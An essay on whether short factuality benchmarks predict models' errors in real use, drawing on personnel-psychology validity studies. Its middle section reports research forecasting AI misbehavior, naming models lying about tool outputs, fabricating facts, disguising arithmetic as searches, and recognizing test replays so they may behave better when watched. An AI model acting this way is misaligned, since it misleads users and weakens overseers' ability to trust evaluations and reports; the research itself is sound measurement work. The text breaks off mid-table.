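Choosing prompts because an older model failed on them favors newer models, even if they are no better overall. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 100 of 1,000 prompts wrongly, and 40 of those prompts are ones they both miss. Users of the old model flag all its errors, and a researcher gives the flagged prompts to both models. If both answer as they did before, the old model will get all 100 wrong and the new one will get only 40 wrong.

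| | All 1,000 prompts | The old model's 100 errors | The new model's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, wrong | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| New model, wrong | 100 | 40 | 100 |

On the flagged prompts, the new model appears to have eliminated 60% of errors. But it makes 60 other errors on prompts that nobody flagged because the old model got them right. In practice, the old model's answers vary, so it would get some of the flagged prompts right on a second attempt, and the apparent gain would be smaller. The gain would disappear only if the old model's errors were no more repeatable than the new one's.

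OpenAI's set comes from users of its "prior models", which may include some older than both of the models it compares. That would reduce the bias but probably not remove it. GPT-5.5 is likely to share more mistakes with GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.6 does, because it is closer to GPT-5.4 in training. The measure of repeated errors is even more prone to this bias, because a new model can avoid an old error by making a different one.

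Personnel psychologists call this criterion contamination. If newer models also tend to score higher on short factuality tests, part of the correlation between those scores and flagged errors will reflect release order. SimpleQA has a milder form of the same problem, because its trainers kept questions that OpenAI's 2024 models had got wrong.

The flagged set is also incomplete, because it contains only errors that users noticed. Users can easily spot a wrong release date for a favourite album, but they may miss an invented detail in an unfamiliar area of tax law, which could do more harm. To compare two models fairly, a developer could collect flagged conversations from users of each and test both models on both sets. In the table's example, the two results would cancel out.

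### AA-Omniscience scores for the same releases

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the same OpenAI releases on AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. At maximum reasoning effort, that rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it didn't reduce errors simply by declining questions it could have answered.

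The share of all questions answered wrongly is easier to compare with errors in use. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% wrongly. Artificial Analysis gave Astra an index of 43 or 44 at slightly lower effort settings. If Astra's index was about the same at maximum effort, it answered about 62% of all questions correctly and about 19% wrongly. On the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 58% correctly and about 38% wrongly.

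| Model, compared with its predecessor | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience, wrong of all questions | User-flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, after GPT-5.4 | 86%, a modest improvement | 37% | 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.5 | 92% | about 38% | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-6 Astra, after GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | about 19% | Substantially fewer errors |

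The large improvement on the short test coincided with the large improvement on real conversations, which is encouraging. The small changes are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate 6 points higher than GPT-5.5's but made slightly fewer errors on flagged conversations. The share of all questions answered wrongly hardly changed, so the models may differ little on either measure, and the hallucination rate may look worse only because of its denominator.

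Three comparisons are too few to show that the test predicts errors. If the two measures were unrelated, they would still move in the same direction in at least two of three comparisons half the time. The flagged conversations also favour the newer model every time, so that measure was likely to improve regardless of the test score. The size of Astra's improvement on both measures is better evidence than the number of agreements, but it is a single case.

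The settings also differ. The hallucination rates of 92% and 51% come from the maximum setting, but OpenAI found that Astra's advantage on flagged conversations was particularly pronounced at very low latency and reasoning settings. People who want a quick answer may therefore gain more from the new model than those two rates suggest.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have kept most of the gain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but Artificial Analysis revised the question set in between, so the newer model may not be worse. If its accuracy is between 60% and 70%, it answers 18–24%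 of the questions wrongly, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's share on the older set.

### A hallucination rate that changed within a day

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra also gave a hallucination rate from an internal benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate changed twice by the following evening:

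| Version of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 2.9 |
| Later that afternoon | 2.0% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 4.7 |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 2.9 |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the test run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. A variation of a few points is tolerable when error rates are around 40%, as on SimpleQA, but when they are around 4% it can be nearly as large as the error rate itself.

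Both models' rates moved in the same direction, so the difference between them was fairly stable, but the ratio changed. Astra appeared to cut errors by 66% in the first version and by 79% in the second. A researcher who uses such rates as a criterion should expect the ranking of two very different models to stay the same after a change like this, but not the ranking of two similar ones.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card gives hardly any details about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the sampling error. With 1,000 answers, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and chance alone would probably not explain a fall to 2.0%. With 100 answers, the margin would be about 4 points.

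According to a note in the announcement, its scores are also the maximum at any effort setting, and Forlini reports that the models in ChatGPT may perform slightly differently. The rate is therefore closer to the maximum performance than to typical performance. A high correlation between this rate and SimpleQA scores that also came from the best settings might not show much about the answers that ordinary users get.

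### Prompts and answers from chat logs

Some academic benchmarks also draw on real conversations, and they aren't limited to one developer's models. FactBench, from 2024, has 1,000 prompts from real users, covering 150 topics and sorted into three levels of difficulty. The prompts were chosen because they often led models to make factual errors. An automatic checker searches the web for each part of an answer and marks that part as supported, unsupported or undecidable.

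In FactBench, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was no more factual than the version with 70 billion, and was less factual on some measures, although closed-book accuracy would suggest that the larger model is more factual. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that model size affects recall more than it affects the tendency to make false claims. FactBench selects prompts that tend to produce errors, so its error rates, like those for flagged conversations, don't estimate how often users encounter errors.

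AuthenHallu, from 2025, consists of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Its annotators judged the answers users had received, rather than a newer model's answers to the same prompts. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the question-answer pairs, and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. SimpleQA doesn't test calculation, so it would miss the most error-prone subject in this sample.

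AuthenHallu is meant to test programs that detect hallucinations, not to rank chatbots. A validity study would need many such exchanges for each model and would have to account for differences in what people ask. If programmers prefer one model and students another, the models' error rates in the logs will differ even if the models are equally accurate. Giving every model the same prompts, as OpenAI and FactBench do, avoids that problem but replaces the answers people actually received.

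### Exam questions and matched real cases

Medicine offers a more direct comparison between test questions and real cases. MedQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. In 2025, researchers matched exam questions with real cases and found that a model was barely more likely to get a case right when it had answered the matching question correctly.

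This relationship is across questions, not across models, so a doctor can't take a model's success on an exam question about a disease as a sign that it will handle a real patient with that disease. Models with higher MedQA scores may still make fewer errors with patients overall.

Several differences between exams and real cases could explain such a weak link. An exam question gives the decisive findings in a few sentences and omits most irrelevant details, whereas a real record can run to many pages and lack the crucial test. The exam also lists possible answers, one of them correct. A model that can state the relevant fact may therefore still fail to apply it to the patient, much as the search agents in the previous section failed to use pages that contained the answer.

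The answers used to grade real cases may also be unreliable. If they come from doctors' records, some will be wrong or only one of several reasonable options, which weakens any relationship with exam results. The comparison also needs many cases when the model is strong. If a model gets 95% of the exam questions right, only one case in twenty can show what happens after a wrong exam answer.

MedQA isn't strictly a short factuality test, because many of its questions require reasoning and a model can't abstain. SimpleQA's questions are further from clinical work, so there is little reason to expect them to predict success on individual cases better than MedQA's do. But they might be more predictive when a user asks for a simple fact, such as the year a drug was approved.

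OpenAI's HealthBench scores models' answers in health conversations, and a newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers the ways clinicians use models. OpenAI says improvements on the newer version have been much more predictive of improvements on other evaluations that it kept separate. But it gives no correlation, and the claim is about performance on those evaluations, not errors with patients.

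## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

When OpenAI published its GPT-5 system card, it already had both the SimpleQA scores and the error counts on ChatGPT prompts, so it could not test either as a forecast of the other. A predictive design avoids this problem. It is strongest when researchers also fix the forecast, the grader and the scoring rule before they see the outcome, so that nobody can pick the version that happens to fit. Such studies are rare for language models. A SimpleQA score published on release day isn't a forecast until someone states what error rate users should expect.

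OpenAI has tried forecasting a model's behavior before release and checking the forecasts afterwards, though for misbehavior in general rather than factual errors. Its method, deployment simulation, uses the unreleased model to replay users' past conversations.

### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on successive versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2, the steps were:

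1. Pick random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, check the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, have the same grader check real conversations with GPT-5.4.

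The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to people who work with documents.

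### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in a public archive on March 6, 2026, and say they did so before the release. But their measurement period, which was to start seven days after release, began on March 12, implying a release on March 5. Time zones may explain the difference, and the forecasts came before the measurement period either way.

The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The main results use these forecasts. GPT-5.4 had already been in use for over six weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after the forecasts were registered.

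The study compares simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2 did. The other uses OpenAI's test of deliberately hard prompts, on which earlier models had misbehaved, and covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test result.

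They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means a better forecast. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. The other was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The table shows the number of behaviors for which simulation gave a better forecast than each alternative, with one-sided p-values for the difference in average loss.

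| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April 20, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The corrected April forecasts did slightly better than the hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that nothing changes.

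OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used early estimates from the method to check for regressions and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehavior. After release, three of the 20 misbehavior rates more than tripled, though the highest of the three reached only 0.2% of replies.

### Large changes and small ones

Simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the hard prompts did. The nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases give 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these and the hard prompts in seven.

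Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties rather than wrong predictions. No model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven times out of ten. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

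A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Selecting the large changes afterwards also biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, which is then off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every selected case. Simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 behaviors whose rates changed by at least that factor, but for only three of the other nine.

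The hard prompts are a useful comparison for SimpleQA because both tests favor questions that earlier models failed. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but it still gave such answers in ordinary conversations, at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The fitted line had predicted a rate of 0.7, and simulation had predicted 12.0.

### The two factual behaviors

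None of the 13 cases concerned facts, but two of the 20 behaviors do. The grader counts a reply under "fabricated facts" if it presents something as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. "Concealed uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. A wrong answer that the model is confident in counts as neither, and many wrong SimpleQA answers may be of this kind. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for these two behaviors and two others that involve tools.

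| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For both factual behaviors, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than simulation. Simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate rose by a fifth. It also predicted that concealed uncertainty would rise by 39%, but that rate barely changed. Because the scoring rule gives common behaviors the most weight, the error on fabricated facts was large enough to make simulation's average worse than that of the no-change forecast. Without that behavior, simulation would have had the better average.

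Simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, which means misreporting or inventing a tool's output. This behavior became three times as common, and simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation underestimated that rate by a factor of 21.

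To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

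Tools remain difficult to simulate because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. In a separate experiment on employees' coding tasks, a language model simulated the tools. When the model had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool results, a judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without this information, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

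The grader is another weak point. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that its grader for fabricated facts is "known to have lower precision", meaning that a larger share of its flags are false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 1,000, it would add 100 flags per 100,000 replies, nearly a third of GPT-5.4's measured rate. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a match between them would show that simulation predicts how often the grader flags replies, which may differ from how often the model fabricates facts.

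### The correlation of 0.91

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates of 20 behaviors in three releases, 60 cases in all. They used logarithms because some behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others.

A high correlation is easy to get this way, because common behaviors tend to stay common. Any forecaster who knew that ChatGPT misrepresents its work far more often than it praises extremists would do well. Measured by correlation, simulation did almost no better for GPT-5.4 than a no-change forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Across 20 behaviors, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

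A harder test is to correlate the predicted changes from GPT-5.2's rates with the actual changes. That correlation is 0.39 for all 20 behaviors and 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the predicted and actual changes are calculated from the same measured rates, so chance errors in those rates affect both. Still, simulation seems to provide real information about what will change, which the correlation of 0.91 can't show.

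In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. An error of that size matches the smallest change that the study classes as large. The typical behavior's rate also varied more over time within a single release than it differed between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the variation within a release.

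None of these correlations shows that simulation ranks models correctly. A buyer choosing between models would need a correlation calculated across models for a single behavior, such as fabricating facts. With only four releases, that correlation would be as uncertain as the one between SimpleQA and errors on ChatGPT prompts.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The rates forecast from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those forecast from recent private data.

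In 63.9% of comparisons, WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. By the formula for choosing between two job applicants, that corresponds to a validity coefficient of about 0.42, which would be respectable for a hiring test.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Across behaviors and models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65. They also ranked the five models separately for each behavior, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. Buyers need this kind of figure, but each ranking covers only five models from one company.

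The two factual behaviors were among the harder ones to forecast. Sheahan and Carroll group them with four others as the most relevant to agents, and report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme ratios probably inflate that number, since the paper reports an average error of only 3.6 times for all the deception-type behaviors, most of which are among the six. Still, short chats from 2023 seem to be a poor guide to products that now search and use tools.

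Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning, which is a further obstacle. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the deception-type behaviors only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect when only the confident answer is visible.

In another experiment, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings of those eleven had a correlation of 0.97. The experiment compares two tests and includes no outcomes from real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both tests may reflect the models' general quality.

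### Later forecasts

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulation so much afterwards that it could not check them fairly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty than for GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates for such behaviors were typically off by a factor of 1.5, a much larger error than the 10% drop it forecast. It therefore compared simulations of the two models, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It tested each change at the 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of behaviors, so one in ten unchanged behaviors would be expected to look significant by chance.

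OpenAI reported a simulation that replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The grader flagged serious misbehavior 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. If newer models can recognize a replay, they may behave better in it than in real use.

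### A parallel study of short factuality tests

Williams and colleagues did not include SimpleQA or any other short factuality test, so their results are not direct evidence about whether such tests work. The results do suggest that, at a minimum, a test should predict a new model's errors better than assuming it will make as many as the old one.

The four models in the GPT-5 system card allow a rough test. A line fitted on logarithmic scales to the results for GPT-4o, o3 and gpt-5-main relates their SimpleQA error rates to their rates of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts. For gpt-5-thinking, which got 40% of SimpleQA wrong, the line predicts that 9.6% of claims would be wrong. That is more than double the actual rate of 4.5%, but closer than the 12.7% predicted by assuming no change from o3. This isn't a real forecast, because the line was fitted in hindsight to only three data points, and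 gpt-5-main came out at the same time as gpt-5-thinking.

A proper study would have to record the shares of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, along with the model's version and settings. Before release, the researchers would use these scores to forecast the model's error rate in deployment as a number, and publish the rule they used. They would also record forecasts based on the old model's error rate and on a general capability score, to see whether the factuality test adds any predictive information. If the developer retrains the model because of a bad forecast, the researchers would need a new forecast for the released version.

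Researchers should measure the outcome on a random sample of real answers over several weeks, and record when the product searched the web and when its instructions changed. They would need both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error. People should check some of the answers that the grader passed and some that it flagged, to estimate how often it misses errors and how often it flags correct answers.

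Sampling enough answers would be fairly easy. Calculator hacking is so rare that OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of conversations to measure it, but if 6% of answers contain a major error, 10,000 answers give a margin of about half a percentage point. Finding enough releases would be harder. Williams and colleagues could check 20 forecasts for each new model, whereas a study of overall factual accuracy would have only one or two. Researchers would need about two dozen independent releases to distinguish a test that predicts the direction of change 75% of the time from a coin toss.

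Those releases should come from several developers, since buyers often choose between companies. Each developer would have to let the same grader check its users' private conversations. WildChat could supply the same prompts for every model, but it can't show how many errors each product's users received.

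## Whether validity found in one deployment carries over to another

Suppose researchers run such a study on a consumer chatbot and find a validity coefficient of 0.5. A hospital choosing a model would need to know whether that figure applies to its own work.

Employers faced the same problem with hiring tests. A test might correlate 0.40 with performance among one firm's clerks and 0.00 among another's. Psychologists such as Edwin Ghiselli, who collected validity coefficients for decades, concluded from this variation that validity depended on details of each workplace. This view, called situational specificity, meant that no firm could rely on another's results and every job needed its own study. As Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) recount in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, it dominated personnel psychology for over 50 years, although nobody specified which details mattered.

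### Schmidt and Hunter's method

In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of the variation came from the studies, not the workplaces. Samples were small, some performance ratings were less reliable than others, and range restriction differed from firm to firm. Their method, validity generalization, estimates how much variation these problems would cause and checks whether any is left over:

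1. Average the coefficients from all the studies, giving larger studies more weight.
2. Calculate the variance of the coefficients around that average.
3. Subtract the variance expected from sampling error, (1 − r̄²)² / (N − 1), where r̄ is the average coefficient and N is the number of people in a study.
4. Subtract the variance expected from differences in reliability and range restriction.

After correction, the remainder estimates how much the true validities differ. Step 3 uses the average coefficient because a single study's coefficient is too noisy. If the true correlation is 0.20 and a study's coefficient is 0.40, using 0.40 in the formula underestimates the sampling variance by 23%. Using a coefficient of 0.00 overestimates it by only 9%, so the errors don't cancel.

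Sampling error alone can explain why the two firms have coefficients of 0.40 and 0.00. Schmidt and colleagues had 57 coefficients for general ability tests among typists, filing clerks and similar workers, with an average of 65 people per study. A typical observed correlation in this literature is 0.20. With 65 people, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.12, so 95% of observed correlations should fall between −0.04 and 0.44 even if the test is equally valid in every workplace.

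Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to 32 sets of studies, each covering one kind of test and one family of clerical jobs. Together, the sets contained about 1,600 coefficients. On average, sampling error and the other artifacts accounted for 82% of the variance, and the true validities had an estimated standard deviation of 0.11. But the sets differed a lot. For typing and dictation tests, artifacts explained only 33% of the variance, and the estimated standard deviation was 0.32.

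They also describe a test of the older view that validity depends on the workplace. If it does, repeated studies in one workplace should produce similar coefficients. Two earlier projects found that coefficients from the same workplace varied about as much as those from different workplaces usually do, and sampling error explained all of the variation. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by randomly dividing a large pool of models into groups of ten and calculating a coefficient for each group in one deployment. The spread of these coefficients would show how much variation to expect between identical deployments.

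The US Department of Labor relied on validity generalization to justify using the General Aptitude Test Battery for jobs across the economy. The National Research Council examined this policy in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989).

### The critics

Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, object that researchers who reject situational specificity have to assume the leftover variance comes from errors nobody corrected for, such as miscalculated coefficients. Schmidt and colleagues reasoned this way in 1993. They listed six further sources of error, including supervisor ratings made for pay decisions rather than for research, and concluded that the true standard deviation was probably close to zero. One of the six, direct range restriction, is well supported. In simulations with 60 people per study, it alone could produce an estimated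 standard deviation of about 0.09 when the true one was zero. Schmidt and colleagues could not measure how much most of the others contributed.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization* that their critics had misunderstood the claim, which is that the whole distribution of validities generalizes, not its average. If the true validities are normally distributed, 90% of them lie above the average minus 1.28 standard deviations, and a test generalizes if even a validity that low is useful.

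This claim is easier to defend, but it gives an employer less information. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that their validity falls between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. At 0.18, an employer who hires the higher scorer of two applicants picks the better worker 56% of the time, and at 0.66 the employer does so 73% of the time. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer compare tests by the low end of the range. Scored questionnaires about an applicant's background have a lower average validity than structured interviews (0.38) but a higher low end (0.26).

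The corrections are also a weak point, because the dispute over range restriction changed many of the averages. The pooled studies may also not represent the jobs people want to fill, since the clerical studies date from the 1920s to the 1970s. Cognitive ability tests have shown lower validity in this century, and Sackett and colleagues relay one explanation, that manufacturing jobs dominated the old data while work today depends more on teams. A validity coefficient can therefore go out of date as the job changes, and this is likely to happen much faster with AI products.

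The method also has little power to detect real differences when studies are small. Suppose a short factuality test's true validity averages 0.5 across deployments with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that most deployments fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. Ten research teams each study one deployment with ten models. Sampling error will account for about 74% of the variance in the observed validities, which looks like a success for validity generalization, and a significance test will detect the real differences only about 19% of the time. Raising that detection rate to 80% would take roughly 125 deployments. Larger studies help more. With 29 models in each of the ten deployments, the rate rises to 54%.

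### What ten models can show

With ten models and an average correlation of 0.5, the expected sampling variance is (1 − 0.25)² / 9, or 0.0625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25. Correlations from about 0 to nearly 1 are therefore unsurprising even if the true correlation is the same in every deployment. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of models. Its ranges are slightly lopsided because a correlation can't exceed 1. The last column gives the statistical power, which is the chance that a study finds a significant correlation at the 5% level.

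| Independent models per study | Standard deviation from sampling error | Range of 95% of results | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | −0.89 to 0.99 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 62% |
| 29 | 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.63 | nearly 100% |

If ten hospitals each studied ten models, about three would find a significant correlation. They might conclude that the test works in only some hospitals. The three significant correlations would also be overestimates, because a correlation among ten models has to reach 0.63 to be significant.

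Suppose that five deployments, with ten models each, produce correlations of 0.85, 0.62, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.10. These results give no reason to think that the test's validity differs between deployments, even though it looks excellent in the first and worthless in the last. The correlations average 0.50, and their variance is 0.063, almost exactly what sampling error alone would produce.

The five results don't show that validity is general either. Results this scattered would still be quite ordinary if the true validities had a standard deviation of 0.2, meaning that the test worked far better in some deployments than in others. But if the same five correlations had come from 100 models per deployment, sampling error would explain a variance of only 0.006, leaving an estimated standard deviation of 0.24 for the true validities.

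### Related models and repeated models

If the models are independent, a study needs about (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3 models to detect a correlation of r with 80% power. That is 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

Models from one family tend to have similar test scores and similar error rates, so a fifth version adds little information to the first four. Let m be the number of models per family, and let a and b be the correlations between members of a family on the test and in deployment. The equivalent number of independent models is then roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ab. This is exact only when the test has no validity, but it is a reasonable guide otherwise. With five models per family and both correlations at 0.7, the divisor is 2.96, so thirty models from six families would count as about ten. To match 29 independent models, a study would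 need about 86 models from 17 families, which is more serious candidates than most product categories have.

In hiring studies, a worker usually has one job, but researchers can run the same ten language models in every deployment. Any oddity of those models then affects all the validity coefficients together, so chance produces less scatter among them than the formula gives. For example, if validity is 0.5 everywhere and error rates in any two deployments correlate at 0.7, the coefficients' expected standard deviation is about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Subtracting the full sampling variance would therefore hide real differences between deployments.

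Reusing models is still a good way to compare deployments, as long as the analysis accounts for the overlap. But it doesn't make the average coefficient much more certain, because ten hospitals that test the same ten models have a sample of ten models, not 100.

### What could make validity differ

Variables that change a test's validity are called moderators. For short factuality tests, at least five are plausible.

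A closed-book test should predict a product's errors less well when the product searches for answers. Suppose that the test correlates 0.7 with accuracy on questions answered from memory and 0.2 with accuracy on searched ones, and that the two kinds of accuracy vary equally between models and are related only through what the test measures. The test's correlation with the product's overall accuracy is then 0.71 if the product searches for 10% of questions and 0.35 if it searches for 80%. Existing data can't confirm such a drop. Short-test scores correlated more weakly with search performance in the FACTS suite than with long-answer performance in HalluLens, but the difference could easily be chance because there were so few models, and the two comparisons used different tests.

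Recall probably matters more for a ten-page report than for a paragraph, so a coefficient from short chats may be too low for a product that writes long reports.

Models rank differently in different subjects, so an overall score could be a good guide for a general chatbot but a poor one for a hospital or law firm.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and an abstention scores zero, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k per 100 questions on the revised AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 5k. Gemini scores higher once k exceeds about 0.53. A trivia app and a hospital could choose different values of k and therefore rank the two models differently, even if both models behaved as they did on the test.

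Training models for a test changes what its scores measure, while the deployed job stays the same. Suppose such training raises models' scores by amounts that vary as much as the models' real knowledge does and are unrelated to it. A validity of 0.50 would then fall to 0.35. A coefficient measured before developers began to train for a test may therefore be too high for later models.

Even with only two levels each, these five moderators define 32 kinds of deployment. Nobody will run 32 validity studies, so buyers will often have to judge whether a study of a different deployment is close enough to their own case.

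### What employment standards require

The United States has rules on when an employer may rely on a validity study from another firm. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four government agencies adopted jointly, apply when a test puts a racial, ethnic or sex group at a disadvantage. An employer may then defend the test with another firm's study if the study clearly shows that the test is valid and the workers in both places "perform substantially the same major work behaviors". Showing that the work is similar requires a job analysis, a systematic description of what the workers do, for both jobs. The study must also include evidence that the test is fair to the groups in the local labor market, where such evidence is feasible.

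Even when the work is similar, an employer may not rely on the study if some other variable in it is likely to affect validity significantly. The employer then normally has to run its own study. The guidelines also rule out several substitutes for evidence of validity, including a test's name or reputation, how often people use it, promotional literature and sellers' testimonials. By that standard, neither the word "factuality" in a benchmark's title nor the benchmark's appearance in every launch announcement would be evidence that it is valid.

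The guidelines warn against trying many tests and keeping the few that work. If a hospital compared ten models' error counts with their scores on 20 benchmarks unrelated to those errors, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant correlation by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the benchmarks are independent). The guidelines also say that evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking candidates by score.

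The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The guidelines never covered the purchase of software, but a hospital or law firm can use their reasoning when buying it.

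### How a hospital or law firm could apply them

The first step is the job analysis. A buyer can draw a few hundred requests from its logs, or from a trial with staff, and sort them by task. The results might look like this next to the consumer chatbot in the validity study:

| | Consumer chatbot | Hospital | Law firm |
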